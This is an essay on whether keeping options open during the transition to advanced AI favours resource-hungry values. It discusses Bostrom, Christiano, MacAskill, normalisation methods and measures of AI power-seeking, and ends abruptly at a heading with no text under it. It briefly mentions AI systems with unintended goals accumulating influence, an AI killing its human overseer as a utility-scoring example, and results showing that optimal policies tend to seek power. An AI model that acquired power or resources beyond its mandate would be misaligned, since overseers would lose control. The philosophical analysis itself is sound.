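# Does Keeping Options Open for Advanced AI Favour Values That Always Want More Resources?

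## What would it mean to keep options open, and which values are being compared?

Some proposals for the transition to advanced AI call for deferral, which means postponing the choice of ultimate values, or what the future should be for, until after that transition. Humanity would first get safely through the arrival of machines more capable than people, while keeping many different futures within reach. It would choose among those futures later, when people know more about ethics and their own situation. Advocates of deferral usually say that people with very different moral views could accept it, because it doesn't decide between those views.

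Keeping options open may greatly favour some values over others, even if the policy itself takes no side. Suppose AI systems spend a century protecting everyone and gathering resources, and only then ask people how to use them. A total utilitarian, for whom an outcome gets better in proportion to the total wellbeing in it, can use every star system the AI has secured. Someone who mainly wants the fishing villages of one coast to carry on has little use for anything beyond that coast. Both have stayed safe and kept their options, but the utilitarian ends the century with vastly more of what she cares about within reach.

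Whether keeping options open favours values that always want more resources depends on what exactly the AI is supposed to keep open and which values are being compared, both of which are less obvious than they look.

### The case for choosing later

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argues that people may be confused about axiology, the theory of what makes outcomes good, and may not yet be able to imagine the best ones. Bostrom pictures a fully reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they could pick a future that only looked best at the time. So there is great option value (the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more, instead of now) in preserving "and ideally improving" humanity's ability to recognise value and steer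 towards it. Above all, humanity has to avoid existential catastrophes, which would end its future or drastically curtail it.

Bostrom then describes the state he would like humanity to reach before it commits itself. People would know much more, have sounder judgement, be much better at solving problems of global coordination, and have much greater technological capabilities and physical resources, and their values would not have been corrupted along the way. Better coordination and more resources would give them more options, and knowledge would help them foresee the results of each. Humanity would have to keep developing to get there. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and get into space.

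An obvious weakness of keeping options open is that somebody else will make the choice. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that an open choice is worth little if indifferent or malicious agents end up making it, and that those are the futures one would most want to insure against. Bostrom's requirement of uncorrupted values avoids this problem only by stipulation, since it describes a state humanity should reach without explaining how to reach it.

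The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, turned much the same idea into a policy for an AI. The AI keeps the humans safe, lets them deliberate however they like, and maximises their option value until they have worked out what they want. It then listens to them and does it. Christiano had in mind competition from AI systems with unintended goals, which might be gathering influence over the long-run future while the humans were still deliberating. The assumption in the title is that for any strategy such a system could use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". If the assumption holds, people can take their time, because their AI can gather influence for them before they have decided how to use it.

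Christiano later tried to write a utility function that would produce this behaviour. For each short stretch of time, the person looks at who they have become and judges how much of their value was lost in the change. Much later, when they are far wiser than the original AI, they score the result. The AI's utility is the product of all these scores. Because the scores are multiplied, a brief disaster, such as the AI killing the human and installing a robot accomplice, brings the product to about zero, and good scores afterwards cannot make up for it.

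Christiano thought this way of aggregating had a lot of problems. Its final scale runs from 0 per cent for a barren universe to 100 per cent for a universe used optimally throughout, so a person who wants most of the universe left barren would find something close to their ideal near zero. Christiano chose the scale for simplicity and mentioned the alternative of scoring the AI's conduct instead of the outcome, so the choice shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, it shows how an assumption about using resources can enter a scheme whose purpose is to avoid assuming what people want.

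The most recent of the well-known versions is the "viatopia" of William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought. A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which a society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. MacAskill contrasts it with utopianism, which picks the destination now, and with fixing whichever problem is most urgent. He thinks a society can be like a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. He borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's provisional list of primary goods for whole societies includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for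 steering well, such as keeping options open and helping people reflect on their values.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill applied similar thinking to the goals of AI systems. He suggested that an AI trained to have no goals might pick up a random one, because nearly everything in its training data comes from agents that have goals. It might be safer to give the AI a broad goal, namely that power stays widely distributed, AIs are not in charge, and people are able to reflect. He called the question of safety empirical.

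### Protecting options and adding to them

All these writers conflate option preservation with accumulation, though one can happen without the other. Option preservation means acting so that many different futures can still be chosen later. Accumulation means adding to the resources available for later choices, as distinct from protecting those already held. A family that can't agree what to do with an inherited farm can insure the house and refuse to sell the land. It can also mortgage the farm to buy the neighbours' fields, on the grounds that the children will be glad of more land whatever they decide. Both keep options open in the ordinary sense, but the mortgage favours the child who wants to farm on a large scale and creates some risk for the child who just wants to keep the orchard.

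The case for preservation has much broader support than the case for accumulation. Bostrom lists varied moral outlooks that would condemn an existential catastrophe, including those of people who care about satisfying preferences, people who feel bound to hand on what their ancestors left them, and religious believers who think God would be displeased to see his creation destroyed. These outlooks give reasons to avoid destroying what exists, but they would need a further argument to justify acquiring other galaxies.

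Yet Bostrom's list of things to aim for includes far greater physical resources, and MacAskill's includes material abundance. Christiano, replying to comments on his post, described the instruction a user would want to give as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's on these questions, is the most explicit. He says humanity should accumulate and preserve "normative option value" while it remains ignorant, and explains the term as "the ability to eventually do the best thing with the most resources". This definition combines preserving the ability to do the best thing with accumulating resources, and accumulation benefits some values more than others.

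The essay *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (August 2026) comes closer to preservation alone. In its proposal, the AI maintains the conditions under which people can go on reflecting about morality, guarantees a floor of welfare, and otherwise does not intervene. The essay describes its target as "primarily defensive and conservative". The proposal also has no single moment at which reflection ends and people use the resources they have saved. MacAskill and Toby Ord's earlier idea of a "long reflection", as the essay presents it, does have such a moment, and a society that expects one has a stronger motive to save resources for it.

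Preserving what one has sometimes requires accumulating more, though. If rival AI systems are expanding, a group that only guards what it has will hold a shrinking share of the total, and may eventually be unable to guard even that. This is Christiano's worry, and it seems right, but it only justifies accumulating as much as safety requires. Accumulating as much as possible, in case somebody turns out to want it, needs a different justification, one that depends on whose values are in question.

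### Which values?

The contrast that people usually draw is between values that are hungry for resources and values that are not. It needs splitting up.

Scope-sensitive values are those on which more resources always make the outcome better. For example, if a donor pays for cataract operations, twice the money lets twice as many people see, and each further operation still matters however many have already been done. In the simplest case, the outcome improves in direct proportion to the resources $r$ devoted to the value, which can be written as $V(r) = r$.

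The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "scope-sensitive ethics" for a looser idea. He tentatively defines it as favouring actions that bring about more of what is intuitively valuable in individual lives, or less of what is bad in them, and favouring them much more strongly when the effect is much larger. He treats this as a matter of degree and does not tie it to utilitarianism. Someone who follows the rule "try to save the world, if it's in danger" can be almost as scope-sensitive in practice as a utilitarian. An average utilitarian, who cares about people's average well-being and not the number of people, is not scope-sensitive in principle. Ngo's definition concerns amounts of good, so applying it to resources requires assuming that more matter and energy can be turned into more of the good in question.

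Scope-sensitive values can also conflict with one another. Someone who cares most about reducing suffering has scope-sensitive values by Ngo's definition, but may fear a large future because it could contain much more suffering. She would welcome more resources only if people who share her concern controlled them.

Satiable values are those that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. Wanting a warm house is one example. Once the house is warm enough, more fuel is no use, and the amount of fuel needed to reach that temperature is the saturation point. If the saturation point is $s$, a simple formula for the value of resources $r$ is $V(r) = r/s$ up to $s$ and $V(r) = 1$ beyond it. If resources then grow from $s$ to a thousand times $s$, the cataract donor's total also grows a thousandfold, while the satiable value stays at 1. A smoother curve such as $1 - e^{-r/s}$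 never quite reaches 1, but it passes 99 per cent by $r = 5s$, so for practical purposes it counts as satiable too. Some values fall in between and are harder to classify. For example, a value that rises by the same step with each doubling of resources has no ceiling, but going from one planet to a billion planets raises it by only about thirty steps.

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz drew this distinction before the debate about AI, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called a principle satiable if one can meet it completely, and insatiable if one can always satisfy it to a higher degree. His example of a satiable principle was making people happy, and his example of an insatiable one was maximising pleasure. He thought utilitarians had mistakenly interpreted the principle of making people happy as a principle of maximising pleasure, and he held that the ideals at the foundation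 of morality and politics are all satiable.

Terence Rajivan Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, argues that he cannot. In later work, Raz considered a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and cannot reach them all. Raz held that there is reason to save all five, and that the lifeguard should save the three because that comes closest to doing everything there is reason to do. Edward replies that a moral theory that includes demands nobody can fulfil must also be open to insatiable principles.

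This objection looks weak for the purpose of comparing resources. One lifeguard cannot save five people, but two perhaps could, and once all five are on the beach the demand has been fully met. A demand can have a saturation point even if present resources are too limited to reach it. That point does, however, depend on the number of swimmers. Similarly, "Everyone should be happy" is satiable for any given population, but if the population keeps growing, so do the resources needed to satisfy it.

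Local values concern particular people, places or traditions rather than the total amount of good. For example, a man may want his grandmother's language to survive in her valley, and another language thriving in ten other valleys would be no substitute. Many local values are satiable, which is probably why people confuse the two, but they don't have to be. A parent may want one particular child to live as long and as securely as possible, and if that child could live for billions of years, there may be no obvious point at which more resources stop helping. A congregation may want an ever larger temple on its one holy site.

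People with non-interventionist values want things left unused or unaltered, as in wilderness conservation or renunciation. An everyday example is a neighbour who wants the bog at the end of the road left undrained. Her wish is also local and satiable, because leaving that one bog alone is enough to satisfy it. Someone who wants all wilderness everywhere to remain untouched has twice as much at stake if there are twice as many lifeless planets. That wish is as sensitive to scale as total utilitarianism, but it is a wish for the planets to be left alone, so an AI that secured a planet by mining it would destroy what she wants preserved.

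Bostrom (2013) considers an event that would reduce biodiversity and do nothing else of significance. He argues that people who are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake have reason to prefer that the event not happen. So moral uncertainty supports both gathering resources for later and leaving some things as they are in the meantime.

The four classes describe different aspects of a value, so they can overlap. "Scope-sensitive" and "satiable" describe how a value responds to quantity, "local" describes what the value is about, and "non-interventionist" describes what its holder wants done. The bog's defender fits three of the four labels. Most people hold several values of different kinds, and would be on more than one side of any contest between them.

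### The charge of hidden victory

Someone who calls deferral a hidden victory for resource-hungry values is making three claims, and they can be true or false separately.

The unequal gains claim is that deferral benefits scope-sensitive values more than others. This seems almost trivially true if gains are counted in star systems and the AI accumulates resources. But the defenders of the fishing villages may get everything they wanted, while the utilitarian gets a small part of what she could use. As a fraction of what each could wish for, the defenders have then gained more. Testing the claim therefore requires a unit of comparison.

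*A growing share of control.* People with scope-sensitive values end up controlling a larger fraction of resources or decisions than they started with. Gains can be unequal even if shares stay the same, because everyone's holdings might grow at the same rate while some people have more use for the growth. Christiano accepts a version of this claim in passing when he says that people who care less than average about the long term will make up a smaller part of the mixture of preferences that shapes it. Shares would matter a great deal if they became permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a reply from Forethought to Bostrom's framework, raises the possibilities that different groups will divide future resources among themselves and that the distribution will be locked in this century.

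The charge of *concealment* is that advocates of deferral present it as neutral when it is not, so that people agree to it without seeing whom it favours. This charge is about candour and consent, since a policy can favour some values and be open about it. The evidence varies by proposal. The essay on maximum entropy morality acknowledges that the constraints it would build into an AI carry substantive moral content, and probably should. Bostrom writes that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, although he also counts permanent stagnation as a form of it, on what he calls purely descriptive criteria. MacAskill is more open to the charge, because he introduces his list as things it would be good for a society to have whatever futures its people are aiming towards, and the first item is material abundance. Someone who wants the asteroids left alone could fairly ask whether that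 abundance would depend on using them.

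## How much does each kind of value gain from waiting?

Counting star systems can't settle whether deferral benefits some values more than others, because a star system may mean a great deal to one person and nothing to another. Decision theory offers a measure that works for people with any values. Suppose someone has to choose an action $a$ and doesn't yet know how good each action would be by her own lights. The value of waiting until she knows is

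$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max_a v(a)\big] - \max_a \mathrm{E}\big[v(a)\big].$$

Here $v(a)$ is how good action $a$ turns out to be, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probabilities. If she chooses now, the best she can do is pick the action with the highest expected value. If she waits, she finds out which possibility is real and picks the best action for it, so her expected value is the average of the best results.

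For example, a village owns a field where it could plant an orchard or build a school. There is an even chance that the number of children will grow. If it grows, the school will be worth 8 and the orchard 2. If it doesn't, the school will be worth 4 and the orchard 10. Choosing either one today yields 6 on average. If the village waits for the next census, it can build the school if the number has grown and plant the orchard if it hasn't, which yields 9 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 3, and the village should wait if the delay loses less value than that.

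The formula never gives a negative number, because the village can still choose later whatever it would have chosen today. It gives zero if the same option is best whatever the census result. Environmental economists use a closely related measure, quasi-option value, for decisions such as whether to flood a valley.

The formula assumes that the list of actions stays the same. If the village also buys the neighbouring fields while it waits, it will have more to choose from. Write $A_0$ for the actions available today and $A_1$ for those available later. The total gain from waiting is then

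$$\Big(\mathrm{E}\big[\max_{A_0} v\big] - \max_{A_0} \mathrm{E}[v]\Big) + \Big(\mathrm{E}\big[\max_{A_1} v\big] - \mathrm{E}\big[\max_{A_0} v\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the gain from learning, and the second is the gain from accumulation. The second is negative if the village loses options while it waits. Arguments for deferral are mostly based on learning, but the proposals often include accumulation too, and the two have very different effects on different values.

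### What learning about one's values is worth

The village was unsure about a fact, but people who favour deferral are more concerned about being unsure what to want. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information about the world can't lower the expected utility of someone who uses it well. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved a counterpart for reflecting on one's own values.

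The running example is an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first they consider only dividing the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind. "Dividing the orange" then splits into two options, one that suits them both and one that suits neither.

The proof for a single person works in the same way. Suppose the action she currently likes best splits into two finer versions, worth $u_1$ and $u_2$, and that without reflection she would end up with the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. She then gets $p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_2$ on average. After reflection she can pick the better version and get $\max\{u_1, u_2\}$. Reflection therefore has a strictly positive expected value unless $u_1 = u_2$, in which case its value is zero.

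The theorem requires that reflection uses up no value. Her current valuation of an action must also equal the average of the valuations she expects to reach by reflecting, because if she expected to think worse of the action later, she should already think worse of it now. Finally, she must be truly unsure what she will find, in a sense that gives exact ties between the finer versions zero probability. London and Mohseni also consider the case where each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of value and later rounds gain less and less. She should then continue as long as the next round gains at least as much value as it uses up, and act at once if even the first round would not.

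The theorem's conditions imply a difference between satiable and scope-sensitive values, although it doesn't compare them explicitly. Suppose someone's values have a maximum of 1 and she is certain that her present plan achieves it. Neither finer version of the plan can be worth more than 1, and together they have to average 1, so both are worth exactly 1. The theorem's conditions rule out this tie. Reflection gains her nothing, and if it has any downside she should decline it.

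Few people are in that position, though. Someone devoted to the fishing villages of one coast may have all the money the villages need without knowing whether a sea wall or a move uphill will save them. If exactly one of the two would work and she has no idea which, choosing now gives her a 50% chance of saving them, and learning first makes success certain. By learning first, she gains 0.5 on a scale where 1 is everything she wants, without needing more resources. Learning can be worth as much to people with modest wants as to anyone else, provided they still make the choice when the time comes.

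### A hundred units

The comparison changes when waiting lets resources accumulate. Suppose the villager's value saturates at 1 unit of resources, so that she scores 1 if she has at least that much and proportionally less if she has less. A total utilitarian scores $R/100$, where $R$ is the number of units devoted to the utilitarian's purposes. Each holds 1 of the world's 2 units today, and the world could have 100 units if everyone waits.

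| What changes while they wait | Villager's score | Utilitarian's score |
|---|---|---|
| The total grows to 100, split equally | 1 → 1 | 0.01 → 0.50 |
| The total grows to 100, and the villager passes on what she can't use | 1 → 1 | 0.01 → 0.99 |
| Each has a better chance of keeping her 1 unit (0.80 → 0.95) | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.008 → 0.0095 |
| The same better chance, but survival also brings the utilitarian 99 units later | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.792 → 0.9405 |

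The villager gains nothing from growth because she already has what she needs. The utilitarian gains 0.49 from an equal split, or 0.98 if the villager hands over her spare 49 units, perhaps in a moral trade. Critics of deferral have this asymmetry in mind.

If waiting only makes each person's holdings safer, the villager gains 0.15 and the utilitarian gains 0.0015, because the holdings at risk are everything the villager wants but only a hundredth of what the utilitarian could use. If survival also lets the utilitarian reach 99 units, her gain rises to 0.1485, almost the same as the villager's. So the advantage to resource-hungry values comes from accumulation, and waiting that only preserves existing holdings can favour easily satisfied values instead.

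The two can also conflict. Suppose the quickest way to gather resources is dangerous, and lowers each person's chance of keeping anything from 0.95 to 0.80, but leaves each survivor with 50 units. The villager's expected score falls by 0.15. The utilitarian's rises from 0.0095 to 0.40, and she would still gain if the chance of survival fell to 0.02. Both would choose to wait, but they would strongly disagree about what the AI should do in the meantime.

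All this assumes that the villager starts with enough. If her villages need 10 units and she has only 1, her score today is 0.1, and an equal split of the hundred units raises it to 1. She gains 0.9 and the utilitarian gains 0.49. Many people with satiable values are far from satisfying them, and they have good reason to want growth until they do.

### Whose scale?

The comparison between 0.15 and 0.0015 assumes that each woman's score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that a hundred units could do for her. But a utility function only fixes how one person's gains compare with each other, so we can multiply the utilitarian's scores by 100 without changing her preferences. The first unit then counts equally for both women. Safer holdings are now worth 0.15 to each of them, or 14.85 to the utilitarian if survival brings her 99 units, and the reversal disappears.

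The villager, however, gains nothing from growth on any scale. We can therefore conclude, without comparing the two scales, that accumulation benefits the utilitarian more. To claim that preservation benefits the villager more, we would have to choose a common scale and defend that choice.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a strong reason to distrust scoring everyone from 0 to 1. In the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, then in any choice whose effects were already known, this discovery would have cut the weight of an unbounded view, on which value has no upper limit, to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be absurd to take utilitarians less seriously because the universe turned out to be big. Similarly, if the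 world's potential turned out to be 10,000 units instead of 100, the utilitarian's score for the first unit would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, though nothing about that unit had changed.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in the case of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares total and average utilitarianism to illustrate how much depends on the scale. If we assume that the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every practical decision, because the real world contains billions of people. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds of $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism does. In both cases, this holds even for someone who thinks the dominant theory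 is much less likely to be true than the other.

The most widely discussed rule for such a person is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, she multiplies the strength of the reasons each theory gives for it by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defends this rule at length.

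Suppose she has 98 per cent credence in the villager's view and 2 per cent in the utilitarian's, and has to decide whether to sacrifice the villager's 1 unit for 99 more units of utilitarian good. If the first unit counts equally on both views, the expected gain from the sacrifice is $0.02 \times 99 = 1.98$ and the expected loss is $0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$. She therefore makes the sacrifice, even though she thinks the utilitarian's view is very unlikely, and she would do so at any credence in it above 1 per cent. On the scale from 0 to 1, the expected gain falls to 0.0198 while the expected loss stays at 0.98, so she refuses.

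Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a scale that gives theories "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions in general. They tentatively recommend variance normalisation, which rescales each theory so that the values it assigns are equally spread out across the options a person might face. They considered two formal definitions of equal say, and only variance normalisation followed from reasonable assumptions under both.

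They reject the scale from 0 to 1 because it gives too much weight to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. Their example is Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. When a murderer comes to her door, she could save her family by lying. If the worst option on each theory counts as equally bad, one lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she has to tell the truth.

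How variance normalisation weighs the villager's view against the utilitarian's depends on which outcomes one thinks possible. Suppose each view's share could be anything from 0 to 100 units, all equally likely. The villager is then content with almost every outcome, so the method gives great weight to the rare one that leaves her with nothing, and the sacrifice requires a credence of about 75 per cent in the utilitarian view. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance of 100 units, with the remaining probability split evenly between 0 units and 1, a credence of about 17 per cent is enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities a person would assign before seeing any evidence, but admit that their preferred version is hard to apply in practice.

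They also discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake on some theory, one should simply say so. The three of them disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The objection seems strong when one person is weighing up theories for herself. It is much weaker when the villager and the utilitarian are two people who both have to live with the result. A policy for the whole of humanity has to deal with both situations.

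A moral parliament doesn't need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) proposed it as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. A theory's delegates can concentrate their influence on the decisions that matter most to them, but they don't get more influence overall by claiming that everything matters enormously.

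With 98 delegates for the villager's view and 2 for the utilitarian's, the parliament would refuse to sacrifice the villager's unit. But suppose there are 100 units to share out. The villager's delegates need only 1, and they believe they have a 2 per cent chance of losing it if the utilitarian's 2 delegates vote against them. They would offer the other 99 units in exchange for those votes. The utilitarian view would then get 99 per cent of the resources with 2 per cent of the credence, even though the procedure is designed to stop views from gaining influence through high stakes. The parliament protects satiable values when they conflict with accumulation, but it has no reason to stop accumulation otherwise.

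This protection has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord show that a moral parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when it votes on them in pairs. Making decisions one at a time can also leave a person with a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. A single vote on all of life's decisions would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

### Total utilitarianism under uncertainty

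The 2 per cent example has a well-known counterpart in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) considered a person who is unsure which theory of the value of populations is correct and ranks options by their expected moral value. They found that as the populations at stake get larger, her ranking ends up matching that of the Total View, the total utilitarian's account of what makes outcomes good, as long as she has some credence in that view, however little. This happens because the amount at stake on the Total View grows without limit, while the amount at stake on nearly all the rival views they considered stays within a fixed bound.

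Greaves and Ord then work through two practical cases with numbers, comparing the Total View with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. In both cases, they assume that improving an existing person's life has the same value on either view.

In the first case, people alive today can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, there would be 70 trillion future lives. Lowering the risk saves 700 million of those lives in expectation, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives. The Total View therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. A person should make the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1 per cent of her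 credence in the person-affecting view.

The second case is settling 100,000 planets. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Launching them would lower people's quality of life by a tenth for a century. The ratio is now 100 million to one. Since reducing extinction risk is a form of preservation and settling planets is a form of accumulation, these figures suggest that moral uncertainty favours the Total View far more strongly for accumulation than for preservation.

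Greaves and Ord note that a critical-level view, rather than the Total View, may prevail at large scales. On such views, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. Someone with credence in several of these views should act as though the level were the average of the views' levels, weighted by her credence in each. If future lives would be mediocre, or if she has a lot of credence in a high critical level, the large number of extra lives counts against expansion and outweighs the views that favour it. Greaves and Ord also think it is an open question whether realistic cases are large enough for the Total View to prevail under methods such as variance normalisation.

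Many people will see this as a reason to give up on expected moral value. If higher stakes give a theory more influence, it seems that any fanatical theory could determine what one should do. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with very little credence in it might still have to arrange her whole life around not killing insects.

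Greaves and Ord take the objection seriously, and agree that a minute credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire shouldn't make anyone do it. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who promises any finite reward, however large, in return for a wallet. Expected utility theory seems to advise handing the wallet over, which is surely wrong. But people don't conclude that they should cancel their home insurance, even though the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1 per cent. Greaves and Ord think the theory needs a repair limited to tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

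Greaves and Ord then argue that their practical cases are more like insurance. The alternatives to the Total View have serious problems of their own, so an honest inquirer should probably give the view at least 1 per cent credence. Its advice in these cases isn't repugnant either, since most people already think that extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be neutral at worst. Still, they accept that a reader might reasonably think their result refutes the method.

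Their defence is persuasive for extinction, where the ratio is 99 to one and a person with serious doubts about the Total View could still end up on the other side. It is less persuasive for settlement. At 100 million to one, someone who is 99 per cent sure that only existing people matter has no practical say in the choice, and the fact that 1 per cent is a respectable credence doesn't change that. The reply about repugnance is also weaker there, because some people do object strongly to settling space. But avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid, or inconsistent in its rankings across choices.

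### Bounded values that want everything

Being bounded is different from being satiable in practice. A view is bounded if there is some amount of value that no possible world could exceed. The villager's view is bounded, and so is one that scores $1 - e^{-r/1000}$, where $r$ is again the number of units. In a world of 100 units, somebody with this second view behaves much like the utilitarian, because she is still far from her maximum score. Going from 1 unit to 50 multiplies her score by about 49, compared with 50 for the utilitarian.

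Forethought argues that on many bounded views, value is in practice proportional to resources. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can only make a small difference to that value, because the universe is far larger than the part people can reach and probably contains many other civilisations. Over a small enough range, any smooth curve relating value to resources looks like a straight line.

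A view is satiable in practice only if its bound applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach. Waste matters much less on such a view. Suppose people today know only a tenth as much as they could about turning resources into good, so each unit does a tenth of the good it could. The villager's 1 unit then gives her a score of 0.1. She can reach 1 either by learning to use that unit properly or by using 10 units as badly as she does now. The utilitarian starts at 0.001. Learning alone takes her to 0.01, and 50 units without learning take her to 0.05, but together they take her to 0.50. Learning and accumulation are substitutes for the villager, but the utilitarian needs both, and the more she has of one, the more she gains from the other.

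This matters because the utilitarian may have a lot to learn. Forethought thinks the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so a future that is close to ideal on a linear view must use nearly all resources in nearly the best way. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of the possible value.

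Having more than enough can also be bad for a satiable value, depending on how it treats bad things. Forethought thinks it more natural to count good and bad things separately, with a limit on how much the good can add up to. Suppose one unit of good brings the villager to her maximum of 1, each unit of bad anywhere in the world subtracts 1, and a hundredth of all resources goes to something bad, such as cruelty to animals. In a world of 2 units, she scores 0.98. In a world of 100 units, there is one unit of bad and she scores 0. The extra good can't make up for this because she had already reached her limit. In Forethought's own example, a civilisation spread across $10^{22}$ stars would fall short of a mostly great future on such a view if one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources went to bad things. More resources are therefore a threat to someone with these values unless there is near-perfect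 control over how people use them.

One can also subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes people much easier to please, since a large surplus of good can offset a large amount of bad. Forethought finds the results hard to believe. For example, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by good elsewhere, adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

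Someone unsure which of these views is right faces the problem of scale again. Forethought compares two policies. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant, free and prosperous society of a hundred billion people, a 5 per cent chance of a near-ideal future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of a near-ideal future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. On an unbounded view, the pleasant society is worth almost nothing compared with the ideal, so the ambitious policy scores about 0.60 and the cautious one about 0.05. On a view bounded in both directions, the pleasant society is worth 0.8 of the ideal, so the cautious policy scores 0.77 and the ambitious one 0.60.

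Forethought also includes a third view, which limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad, and gives all three views equal credence. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is treated as the same size on all three views, the cautious policy wins easily. It wins narrowly under variance normalisation. The ambitious policy wins if one instead matches the views in pairs, using the kinds of outcome on which each pair seems to agree. Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should usually count for more when all the options are better than extinction.

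Forethought mentions an argument for the opposite conclusion in a note, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes it in more detail. A total utilitarian who didn't yet know which universe she lived in would want most of her influence in universes with far more resources than this one. She would have traded away her influence here to get it, so perhaps she should now behave as if she had made the trade. The villager would then have a stronger claim to decide what happens in our universe, and the utilitarian would have little say. But nobody made this trade, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* grants that she may well refuse to honour it.

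## Do the ways of measuring an AI's effect on options already favour some values?

To preserve people's options, an AI needs a way to tell which of two actions leaves more of them open. If people have postponed the choice of values, the AI needs a score that works before anyone knows which values will prevail. Researchers have proposed several scores that look impartial because none is defined in terms of a particular human value, but these scores can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

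### States, information and goals

The simplest measure is the number of reachable states, meaning the conditions of the world that someone could still bring about. Calculating it requires only a map of which states lead to which.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, also takes account of how reliably actions produce results. It measures how much information a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world:

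$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi} I_{\pi}(a; s').$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability that she picks each action $a$, and $I$ is the mutual information between the action and the resulting state $s'$, or how much an observer could learn about one from seeing the other. When results are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so if eight switches each light a different lamp, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If every switch instead lights one of the eight lamps at random, her empowerment is zero, although she can still reach the same eight states.

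Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Their own measure, POWER, starts from goals. It takes a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of possible goals, works out how well someone could do on each goal from the state $s$, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

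Each goal is a function $R$ that gives every state a reward, and $V^*_R$ is the total reward from following the best plan for that goal. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts the present state's reward because nobody can now affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose someone can choose between $n$ permanent outcomes, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Her POWER is $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 when there is one outcome and 2/3 when there are two. Turner and colleagues say that the result depends on the distribution of rewards. Some distributions even give the highest POWER to the state in which the agent has been shut down.

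### Mining the moon

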